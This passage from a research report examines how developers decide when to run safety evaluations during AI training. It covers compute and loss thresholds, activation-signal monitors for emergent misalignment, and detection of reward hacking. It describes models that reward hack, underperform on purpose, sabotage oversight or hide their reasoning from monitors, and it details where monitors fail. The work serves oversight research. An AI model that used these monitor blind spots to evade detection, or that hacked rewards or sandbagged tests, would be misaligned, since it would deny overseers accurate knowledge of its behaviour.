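Even so, developers already use a noticeable share of their compute for checks. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) examined the computing logs of Moshi, a speech model. Evaluation used 7.2% of the project's compute and validation another 2.8%. About a quarter of the evaluation compute went to generating samples for people to judge. By comparison, running the 58-hour agent suite on all 24 Steerling checkpoints would take 0.9% of the model's pre-training compute.

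### Staff work that AI agents now do

AI agents can take over much of the setup and review. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of auditing a 500-task benchmark with Claude Opus 4.7 at $200 to $400. If reviewing a transcript cost the same as auditing a task, an agent could read all 1,000 transcripts from one checkpoint for $400 to $800. A person would need 100 hours, which would cost $15,000.

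Models also do most of the grading. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, none of the 36 final checkpoints they regraded switched between safe and dangerous, although the two judges disagreed about some individual answers. A coding agent could probably also run the LLC sweep and sort the traces, since the common failures have recognizable shapes.

People still have to decide what to measure and when to act, and Steerling's developers had trouble with both. Their regular sweep included no math or coding tests, so they discovered only at the end of pre-training that the model was weak in these areas. Running the standard GSM8K (math) and HumanEval (coding) tests at all 24 checkpoints would have taken about 1.5 GPU-hours, assuming 300 tokens per answer. The team later trained on another 150 billion tokens, partly to fix these weaknesses, which would take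 around 20,000 GPU-hours at the original rate.

The team measured general knowledge with MMLU. The score began falling around the middle of the run and eventually fell about a quarter below its peak. The team expected some of the troubling signals to recover and continued the run to the end. Afterwards, they traced the decline to a training schedule that masked too much of the text.

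## Compute, loss and short benchmarks as triggers in use

A score at every checkpoint is useful only if the developer has decided what to do when it changes. Safety policies and some regulations set rules for this. The earliest rules used training compute, which developers already track.

### Fixed multiples of compute

In 2023 Anthropic committed to testing its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. Effective compute is computation adjusted for better algorithms, so a more efficient training method counts as extra compute. Anthropic also promised to test every three months, to account for improvements in fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, used a twofold increase in effective compute instead of a fourfold one. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI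 Safety Policies*, early policies typically scheduled evaluations during training, before deployment and afterward.

Triggering evaluations at a fixed multiple of effective compute leaves the longest gap between them at the end of a run. Suppose Steerling-8B, which had 24 checkpoints over about 21 days, had come after a model that used a sixteenth as much effective compute.

| Rule | Checkpoints tested | Longest gap |
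|---|---|---|
| Every twofold increase | 3, 6, 12 and 24 | 12 checkpoints, or about 10 days |
| Every fourfold increase | 6 and 24 | 18 checkpoints, or about 16 days |
| Every three months | Possibly none | The whole run |

Hillebrandt proposed the opposite, with intervals that shorten as training proceeds. A fourfold gap in compute between tests could also miss most of the development of some abilities. In-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, emerged over roughly a fivefold increase in compute.

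Compute multiples also work poorly as triggers for post-training. If reinforcement learning adds 20% to a model's total compute, neither rule requires a new test, even if the model has changed a lot.

Compute now has a different role in OpenAI's policies, where it helps determine which models are covered. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026, applies to models covered by California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act. Both laws identify these models by total training compute. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25. Steerling's pre-training used less than 1% of either threshold.

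Some developers use a similar cutoff internally, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Training runs below it can skip capability assessments unless the model's specialization calls for a closer look, as with a model trained mainly on biological sequences. The cutoff helps a developer choose which runs to monitor, but not which checkpoints to test within a run.

### Rules with two tiers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework now divides testing into automated "scalable evaluations" and "deep dives", in which experts gather further evidence. OpenAI (2026) says this framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

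The Frontier Governance Framework follows the same pattern. Before deploying a covered model, OpenAI runs scalable evaluations that measure proxies for dangerous capabilities. It decides beforehand what performance would indicate that the model may have reached a new risk tier. To validate the results, it also considers evidence such as red-teaming by human experts, expert consultations and resource-intensive third-party evaluations. The final decision is a judgment based on all the evidence, so a high score alone doesn't determine it.

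A low score on some of the tests can help rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, but a high score doesn't establish that it has. Even a low score needs a safety margin, because OpenAI treats the ability it elicits in a one-time test as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use.

In some cases where OpenAI couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it treated the model as if it had. A developer can therefore respond to a worrying signal by adding safeguards instead of running a conclusive evaluation. This makes more sense when the safeguards are easy to add, such as tighter limits on access to the weights, than when the only adequate safeguard is to stop the run.

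OpenAI's framework allows risk assessment during development, but it ties this set of evaluations to deployment. Testing a release candidate in two tiers takes less work than running every evaluation on it, but it does not detect risks in earlier checkpoints.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, comes closer to tiered monitoring. Developers who follow it run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or other criteria, but must justify their choice. Depending on the results, they then broaden or deepen the assessment, or carry out a full one.

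A trigger point in the Code is the moment when the developer runs the lightweight test, not the score that leads to escalation. The Code sets no common threshold for escalation, so two developers could comply while escalating at very different scores.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the frontier, also starts with low-cost evaluations. It sets a general capability threshold, "pre-hazard" thresholds, and thresholds for hazardous capabilities. A general capability threshold is a better first screen for skills such as hacking than for dangerous propensities.

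### Leading indicators

The Frontier Model Forum describes a practice that applies to checkpoints. Developers with many models in training may continuously run lightweight assessments of relative capability, using benchmarks or perplexity. The Forum calls these assessments leading indicators. If the results depart widely from the pattern of earlier model generations, developers can respond with more rigorous testing, even though nobody can yet reliably predict what a given benchmark gain means for real-world ability.

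The best indicator can vary between runs, and a benchmark isn't useful if the new model will answer nearly every question correctly. Some developers have begun to build dashboards that show the indicators in real time, but the Forum says this is not yet established practice.

Developers can also decide in advance to run a comprehensive assessment after a certain gain in performance or a certain amount of time, regardless of how close the model seems to a dangerous level. The Forum notes that developers may err on the side of testing too many models, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. If the tests confirm a problem during training, the developer may strengthen security for the rest of the run, restrict access to the model or add safeguards before using it internally.

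All-or-nothing scoring can delay the signal that a model is improving. Suppose a task has five steps, and the model has the same independent chance of completing each one. If that chance is 40%, the model finishes the whole task 1% of the time. This rises to 8% at a 60% chance per step and 33% at 80%. If the test gave credit for each step, the improvement from 40% to 60% would raise the score by 20 percentage points instead of 7. Some developers are exploring partial credit and tasks of graded difficulty for this reason.

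The Forum also suggests that an unexpectedly low score can justify more thorough testing. The test may be faulty, or the model may be underperforming on purpose, and a trigger set only for high scores would miss both.

Adding a lower threshold increases the number of false alarms. Suppose a benchmark has 600 questions, and the developer expects a checkpoint to answer 60% correctly. The standard error is

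√(0.6 × 0.4 / 600) = 0.02

or 2 percentage points. If the checkpoint is exactly as able as expected, it has about a 2.3% chance of scoring above 64%. It has the same chance of scoring below 56%. Over 24 such checkpoints, using both thresholds would produce about 1.1 false alarms on average, compared with 0.5 for the upper one alone.

Responding to the extra alarms need not take many resources. The developer can start by rerunning the benchmark and checking for crashes or refusals, and try further elicitation only if the score stays low. Steerling's long decline in general knowledge could have triggered an alarm with a lower threshold, but not one with only an upper threshold.

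Some changes to a model don't show up in general benchmarks. The Forum gives the example of a new modality that makes a model more useful for laboratory work. Such a model could warrant thorough testing even if it scores below the frontier overall. Developers therefore also need triggers for planned changes, such as adding a new type of input or tool.

### Monitoring during training at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes a stricter rule for reinforcement learning, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI. Its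 early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

A tiered monitor lets training continue until a signal crosses a threshold. OpenAI's proposal would reverse this default by requiring the developer to have a positive case for continuing. The fact that no signal had crossed its threshold would be only one piece of evidence, and its weight would depend on how often the monitor misses real problems.

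OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) described a layered system for reviewing the company's internal agents, in which probes come first and more intensive review by models and people follows. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) covers monitoring during training, fixed test sets, monitoring after deployment and adversarial auditing. The fixed tests measure risks the company already knows about, while monitoring helps it understand how models behave in training and in use. OpenAI has also brought in outside assessors to evaluate its models' alignment and its monitoring systems (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

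Monitoring during reinforcement learning can use the task attempts the model already produces. But the tasks change along with the model, so a rise in bad behavior could mean that the model got worse or that its tasks gave it more opportunities to misbehave. Repeating a small, fixed set of tasks at each checkpoint would help distinguish these causes.

Acting on a warning can delay training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath in 2026 that unreleased models were showing misalignment. OpenAI had paused training on its model Astra for two weeks and was holding back a larger run while it added new safeguards.

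### The dispute over pretraining loss

Loss probably requires less extra compute than any other signal a developer can get from a model, since training already calculates it. For a language model, it is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model assigns four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, its loss is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.8, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

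In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. In a December response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer describes the proposal as a set of common limits based on loss and other measurements (Kaplan, 2026). Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior. The limit would work like a trigger threshold, but crossing it would require proven oversight as well as a further test.

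Pachocki also published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of unseen text from the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss (the logarithm of perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

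These figures show why loss is an appealing trigger. A rule requiring a full evaluation after every 0.02 drop in loss would have triggered one about every 11 months in the earlier period and about every seven weeks in the later one. A rule based on raw compute could miss the part of such an acceleration that came from more efficient training. For a similar reason, a METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considered perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, though perhaps not exactly the right one. Effective compute is meant to include efficiency gains too, but someone has to estimate them, whereas a lower loss shows their effect directly.

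Cotra has also called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits on. But comparing it across models is a problem in practice because, as Mowshowitz points out, scores depend on the training data, the training method and the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 225. The average loss per token is 0.9 if the tokenizer divides the passage into 250 tokens and 1.0 if it divides it into 225, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. Measuring loss per character would fix the tokenizer problem.

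The philosopher Toby Ord has also questioned the recent acceleration, suggesting that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out text.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, and he published Anthropic's own loss curve in response. He mainly objects that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports the figures he used. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

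OpenAI's own data support this objection. Mowshowitz observes that the published curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 therefore seems to have come after pre-training, and a trigger based only on pre-training loss would have missed it.

凤凰网 reports two other objections from Kaplan, both about incentives. A company could easily avoid a limit by adjusting its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker. A limit on pre-training could also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

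Pachocki wanted limits based on loss and other measurements, and Kaplan would also keep loss as one measure among several, so their positions are closer than they sound. Kaplan would add the model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The remaining question is how much weight to give loss, and there is a strong case against relying on it alone.

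Some of these objections matter less when a developer is monitoring a single pre-training run. The tokenizer and the test text stay the same, so the developer can compare losses between checkpoints. The developer also has less reason to manipulate the loss, although a team that expects a two-week pause when the loss crosses a threshold might still be tempted.

A different problem remains, which is that average loss can hide a narrow skill. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and training raises the model's probability for those tokens from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by only

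ln(0.90 / 0.01) / 10,000 = 0.00045

This is about a fiftieth of the yearly decline in OpenAI's models before 2026. Measuring loss separately on text that requires the skill would make the change obvious, but it requires choosing the skill in advance. The same limitation applies to propensities, and researchers testing monitors for emergent misalignment use training loss mainly as a baseline to beat.

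Loss may be a better trigger for checking whether oversight still works. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that base models with lower perplexity reason better without writing out their steps. Such models may be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, so a drop in loss would be a sensible reason to test whether a monitor that reads this reasoning still catches misbehavior.

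However, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's ability to control what its written reasoning shows. Pretraining loss wouldn't reveal that change, so a developer would need to repeat the test during post-training whatever the loss had been. Pachocki and colleagues also describe both abilities as imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model.

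### Predicting trouble from training logs

A developer needs a good forecast of the normal pattern to notice a departure from it. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models and statistical methods forecast training curves, using 682 real runs that covered pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Each method predicted the rest of a run's curve from the first 20%. The language models also received the settings, a description of the experiment and parts of the code.

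The researchers gave each forecast a skill score by comparing it with the simple prediction that the curve would stay at its last observed value. A score of 0 means the forecast was no better than that prediction, and 1 means it was perfect. If the simple prediction is off by 0.10 and the forecast by 0.034, the skill is 0.66.

| Runs | Best language model | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
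| Pre-training and fine-tuning loss | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning reward | 0.43 | 0.13 |

Loss curves are fairly predictable, and a simple curve fit forecasts them almost as well as a language model does. Giving the forecaster related runs cut the error on loss curves by a further 39%, which favors developers that keep detailed records of past training. Reward curves from reinforcement learning are noisier, so an unexpected movement in reward is weaker evidence that something has changed. This is unfortunate because reward hacking arises at this stage. On sparsely recorded runs from a public model-sharing site, every method lost most of its forecasting skill.

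Predicting failure was harder still. No method reliably distinguished runs that would eventually fail from healthy ones in advance.

An unreliable monitor is a poor choice as the only trigger for an expensive evaluation. Suppose 10 of 100 runs will fail, and a monitor catches half of them but also flags one in five healthy runs. It would flag 5 failing runs and 18 healthy ones, so nearly four in five alarms would be false, and it would miss the other 5 failures.

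A run can also be dangerous without failing. A model that has learned to hack its reward may have a smoothly rising reward curve, and its log could look better than that of a model doing the task as intended.

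## Tests of activation signals as triggers during fine-tuning

Activation signals might catch dangers that loss and reward curves miss, but they are useful as triggers only if they move no later than the dangerous property, which is the second premise of the case for tiering. The most direct test comes from Nghiem and colleagues, who propose reading seven traits at every checkpoint and running a behavioral evaluation when the reading looks bad. Their monitor fired by the time misalignment appeared in 20 of 24 dangerous runs. But it rarely fired earlier, and it failed badly in some settings it was not calibrated for.

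### How the monitor works

Nghiem and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B). Every 10 training steps, they measured how far the checkpoint had drifted along seven fixed directions taken from the original model, one each for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, sycophancy, confidence and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Each measurement used 115 prompts, which ranged from technical questions to requests for emotional support and did not mention any of the seven traits.

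The researchers divided each drift by the size of the original activation and fed the seven numbers to a regressor, which predicts the percentage of the checkpoint's answers that are misaligned. The monitor flags the checkpoint if the prediction is above 6%.

Each model has its own regressor. The main results use a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. One tree might predict a misalignment rate of 15% if harmlessness has fallen and power-seeking has risen by more than certain amounts, and 2% otherwise. Each tree's prediction is an average of misalignment rates from the calibration runs, so a forest cannot predict a rate higher than the highest in its calibration data.

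The calibration runs used four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, a mostly harmless mixture that included some compliance with harmful requests, and ordinary math problems. The researchers then tested the monitor on three others: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with negative associations.

To measure each checkpoint's actual misalignment rate, the researchers had it answer 72 open-ended questions, such as what it would wish for. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and separately for coherence. The researchers excluded refusals, code and incoherent answers, and counted each remaining answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment. If none of the 72 answers is excluded, a checkpoint counts as dangerous when at least five are misaligned.

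With so few questions, the labels are noisy near the cutoff, so no monitor could match them perfectly. A checkpoint whose true rate of misaligned answers is 4% has about a 16% chance of producing five or more, and one whose true rate is 10% has about a 14% chance of producing four or fewer.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates can behave very differently, and that a low rate can hide a large shift in one behavior. Nghiem and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing their monitor with a second test, which used 140 different prompts and another scoring system. The two agreed on 96% of checkpoints, but for Qwen the monitor missed 21% of the checkpoints that the second test classed as dangerous.

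### Results on new datasets

On the 468 test checkpoints, the researchers compared their seven traits with several other signals, fitting each one on the same calibration runs.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil" persona direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven directions found from the drift itself | 18.0% | 2.0% |
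| Overall size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits affects how many dangerous checkpoints the monitor misses. It missed 37% when the researchers used seven unrelated concepts, such as humor and formality, and 44% when they used random directions.

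Most of the drift lies along one axis, on which harmlessness and helpfulness fall while power-seeking rises. But a monitor that used only this axis missed 19% of dangerous checkpoints. For example, the other traits distinguished two Llama runs that had moved equally far along the axis but had misalignment rates of 4% and 29%.

Monitoring all seven traits is safer than monitoring fewer, since the useful traits differ between models, and it adds almost no computation. A smaller battery might be enough, as a monitor using only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility made the same decisions as the full one. However, a different set of three, which had looked robust in calibration, missed every dangerous Llama checkpoint.

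There are two reasons to expect higher error rates in practice. One is that the results depend on the choice of regressor. Given the same seven numbers, another standard method, gradient boosting, flagged 11.6% of safe checkpoints, and a linear model missed 16.6% of dangerous ones. The calibration data gave little reason to prefer the random forest over gradient boosting.

The test was also fairly easy. The 12 runs on number sequences all stayed safe, and their activations moved little. The 24 dangerous runs all involved harmful advice, which resembles the bad medical advice in the calibration data. When the researchers left the medical dataset out of calibration and tested on it instead, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma.

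### Matched harmless and dangerous runs

A monitor might detect only that fine-tuning has changed the model a lot. To check this, Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of stories endorsing reckless behavior in extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each of the same prompts. They fine-tuned each model separately on the two versions, with three runs for each. The table shows the average misalignment rates at the end of training.

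| Model | Reckless stories: measured | Reckless stories: predicted | Safe stories: measured | Safe stories: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 26.4% | 14.7% | 0% | 4.3% |
| Llama | 22.2% | 16.3% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Gemma | 21.7% | 16.3% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen | 7.4% | 6.4% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

For Llama, the safe stories caused 72% as much drift as the reckless ones, but the predicted misalignment was 21% as high. The monitor's prediction therefore depends on the content of the training data as well as the amount of drift.

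Across the 312 checkpoints from these runs, the monitor missed 6 of the 96 dangerous ones and flagged 2 of the 216 safe ones. Four of the misses were among Qwen's eight dangerous checkpoints. All six misses had measured rates between 6% and 8.3%, where the labels are unreliable. These results are stronger evidence for the monitor than the main test, because the two sets of runs differed only in the text the models learned to write.

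### Why the monitor gives little advance warning

Nghiem and colleagues counted lead time from the first alarm to the first checkpoint with a measured rate above 6%. Among the 24 dangerous runs in the main test, the alarm came before that checkpoint in four, at it in 16, and after it in four. The average lead time was 0.4 steps and the median was zero, so the typical alarm gave no warning that could be measured with checkpoints 10 steps apart.

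The early alarms all came in runs on financial advice. All three Llama runs had a lead of 10 steps, and one Qwen run had a lead of 20. The consistency across the Llama runs suggests that some combinations of model and data give a short warning, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which ones.

The late alarms show that the 1.8% miss rate makes the monitor look more reliable as a trigger than it is. In each of the four late runs, the monitor must have missed the first dangerous checkpoint. It missed only four dangerous checkpoints in the whole test, so every miss came at the onset of misalignment. It therefore missed 4 of the 24 first dangerous checkpoints, or 17%. Most of the other dangerous checkpoints came later in their runs, when the drift was easier to detect.

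However, each late alarm came just one checkpoint after the onset. A developer who ran a full evaluation at every flag would have found the problem within 10 steps in all 24 runs, and could have returned to an earlier checkpoint. This is useful for screening, but not enough for a developer who needs to act before the dangerous behavior exists, for example because the model might misuse its access during training.

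All five false alarms came shortly before misalignment appeared, in runs that later became dangerous. As in the earlier ten-checkpoint example, these alarms would have helped only a developer who kept testing after a clean result.

### Other internal signals

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found more encouraging evidence for early detection. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in GPT-4o that activates on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on 6,000 examples, varying the share that contained insecure code or wrong health advice. The feature became substantially more active when 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

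This shows that an internal signal can be more sensitive than a behavioral test. But the comparison is between finished models trained on different mixtures, so it doesn't show how many training steps of warning the feature would give. A model trained on 5% bad data might never become misaligned, in which case an alarm would be false by the standard Nghiem and colleagues use. The same feature was also more active in a model trained to reward hack that scored 0% on the misalignment test. That model showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on other tests, so in this case the feature detected a real problem.

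Signals from the weights have done worse. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They looked for sudden turns in the path of the LoRA weights and spikes in gradient size, two signals that earlier research had linked to the onset of misalignment. In the first phase, the path turned around step 200, but the turn didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. In later phases, the path turned repeatedly, whether the model was getting better or worse.

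A difference in answer length also produced a misleading result in the study. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, and further risky advice no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again. A monitor calibrated on such data might learn to detect the difference in length instead of the danger.

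### What calibration and monitoring cost

The appendix to Nghiem and colleagues' paper separates the one-time calibration from the work at each checkpoint, but doesn't give hours or prices for either. A reading takes 115 prompts, seven projections and one call to the regressor. The behavioral test it might trigger takes 72 generated answers and two judge calls per answer.

Calibrating the monitor for one model requires running this test on every checkpoint of 12 runs. A developer who would otherwise test every checkpoint therefore can't run the test less often until at least the 13th run.

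The test is also short, generating at most 43,200 tokens at up to 600 tokens per answer. This would take about 22 GPU-seconds at the speed estimated for Steerling-8B, so a developer could easily run the test at every checkpoint without a monitor. The monitor would save much more time and compute if it triggered long agent evaluations or expert reviews, but Nghiem and colleagues didn't compare their signal with either, so it's still unknown whether the signal predicts the results of such evaluations.

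### Where the monitor fails

The researchers changed one part of the setup at a time to see how far a calibrated monitor could be reused. All the results below are for random forests.

| Change | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Reworded prompts for extracting the traits | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0% |
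| Phi-4 14B, calibrated on the four smaller models | 0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 14B, calibrated on the four smaller models | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 14B, recalibrated on its own runs | 16.4% | 0% |
| No harmful advice in the calibration data | 7.6% | 5.3% |
| No harmful advice or reckless sports stories | 68.0% | 0% |
| Starting model already misaligned | 100% | 0% |

In full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, the drift leveled off within 10 steps, compared with around 60 for LoRA. The monitor still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUC of 0.93, but its predictions were too low. Lowering the alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% would have cut the misses to 8.9%, but the researchers found that threshold using the test labels, which a developer wouldn't have.

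Among the 14-billion-parameter models, the monitor worked on Phi-4 but missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints on Qwen 14B, even though the calibration data included a smaller Qwen model and nothing from the Phi family. Similarity between models is therefore a poor guide to whether a monitor will transfer.

Gaps in the calibration data can make detection impossible. Without the harmful advice and the sports stories, the calibration data for Qwen 7B and Gemma contained no dangerous checkpoints. A random forest trained only on rates of 6% or less can't predict a higher one, so the monitors for these two models missed every dangerous checkpoint. Mistral's monitor missed only 1.9%, because Mistral had become misaligned on other calibration datasets. A developer needs examples of failure for each model, which may mean deliberately training it to misbehave.

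The monitor never fired in the nine test runs that began from a misaligned model, probably because it measures change since the start of fine-tuning and these models had little room to change further. Recalibration didn't solve the problem. With the cutoff for danger at 15% or lower, the recalibrated monitor flagged every checkpoint. At 22%, it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones. Developers often fine-tune a model in several stages, so they would need to evaluate the starting model thoroughly before relying on this kind of monitor.

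Longer runs instead cause false alarms, because harmless training also accumulates drift. In a harmless run of 626 steps, an alarm based only on the main axis of drift flagged about 69% of checkpoints. The researchers largely fixed this by adding the step number as an input and a long harmless run to the calibration data. The new alarm flagged every dangerous checkpoint in a long run on financial advice, and at most 2.8% of safe ones for any model. But it was reliable only with the single axis. Versions with all seven traits flagged up to 95% of one model's harmless checkpoints.

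In most of the severe failures in the table, the monitor raised no false alarms. A developer could easily take the lack of alarms as good news. The simplest way to discover that the monitor had stopped working would be to run the behavioral test on some unflagged checkpoints.

### Testing behavior at every checkpoint instead

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. They saved about eight checkpoints in each run of around 40 steps and tested the checkpoints' outputs rather than using an internal signal. The test had 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The model completed each sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the results.

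For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on secure code. They counted a checkpoint as safe if its alignment scores were not significantly worse than the second copy's. They then looked for the last safe checkpoint in each run. Only two models became misaligned in both of their runs, and three more did in one. The table lists these seven runs and the share of the intended coding skill the model had learned by the last safe checkpoint in each.

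| Model | Last safe step | Skill learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |

In five of the seven runs, a developer could have stopped before misalignment appeared and kept at least 90% of the skill. This casts serious doubt on the need for an activation monitor, at least when the behavioral test is short. Running the full test on every checkpoint of one run and its comparison run would take about 11,500 completions, roughly as many as calibrating Nghiem and colleagues' monitor for one model. Direct testing therefore looks better for a developer with one or two runs to check, while the monitor becomes more attractive with dozens of similar runs.

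The results were worse for fine-tuning on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and the last safe checkpoint came after an average of only 39% of the improvement in loss. None of the models had a safe checkpoint with at least 90% of that improvement, probably because reckless medical advice is itself close to the behavior the test measures. An earlier warning would not help much, since the developer would have to change the data or the training method instead of stopping sooner.

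A non-significant test result also doesn't prove that a checkpoint is safe. Schreiber and Goldstein gave their early-stopped models system prompts telling them to be evil or malicious. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B then gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained version and 21–27% for the copy trained on secure code. Stopping early seems to have hidden the problem in this model without preventing it. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 was much closer to its secure-code copy.

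The choice of which behavior to test for also matters. Of the coding runs, 15 showed misalignment or a loss of truthfulness, but only 5 showed both, so testing for just one would have missed many cases of the other.

Neither study compared the two approaches on the same runs. A useful experiment would check whether trait readings had already moved at Qwen3-235B's apparently safe checkpoint. If they had, the activation signal would have detected a change that frequent behavioral testing missed.

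### What is missing for reinforcement learning and pre-training

Nghiem and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning and describe reinforcement learning as an open question. The closest published test in that setting is *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), which uses probes to calculate a score meant to predict reward hacking. Averaged over the runs, the score crossed 0.35 near step 124, and the hacking rate reached a sustained 25% of attempts near step 164. This lead of about 40 steps is much longer than any that Nghiem and colleagues found. Among checkpoints that had so far hacked little, higher scores also predicted more hacking later.

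This is the best evidence that an activation signal can give advance warning, but it doesn't yet test a trigger. The researchers call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, so they didn't fix it in advance and apply it to new runs. Averaging can also hide runs in which the signal came late. A developer would need to know how often the score crosses the threshold in runs in which hacking never emerges.

Calibration may also be harder for reinforcement learning. *SimHack* (2026) found that the same starting model can begin hacking at very different times under different training recipes, and that its initial rate of hacking doesn't determine when it begins. A monitor calibrated on one set of tasks and rewards might therefore be inaccurate on another.

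The signal may also be weaker. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked internal features while models learned mathematical reasoning. The changes were small and gradual, and mostly concerned the format of the answers. The study didn't test for anything dangerous, but in such a run, formatting changes could easily trigger a monitor of overall drift.

Several other studies supply parts of the test that is needed:

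- *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tested an activation monitor on models it had not been fitted to. They came from fine-tuning on data with 5% to 90% reward-hacking examples, though, and not from successive checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run.
- *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked features through a real run in which agents earned a small reward for each message. The agents learned to send duplicates, and the researchers were surprised to find them duplicating diary entries too, which earned nothing. They found this by investigating the run, without setting an alarm.
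- *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a repeatable definition of onset. It looks for the first step at which the reward has pulled away from a cleaner measure of quality and the model is visibly using a shortcut. The researchers apply 12 pairs of thresholds and take the most common answer, which makes lead times less dependent on one arbitrary cutoff.
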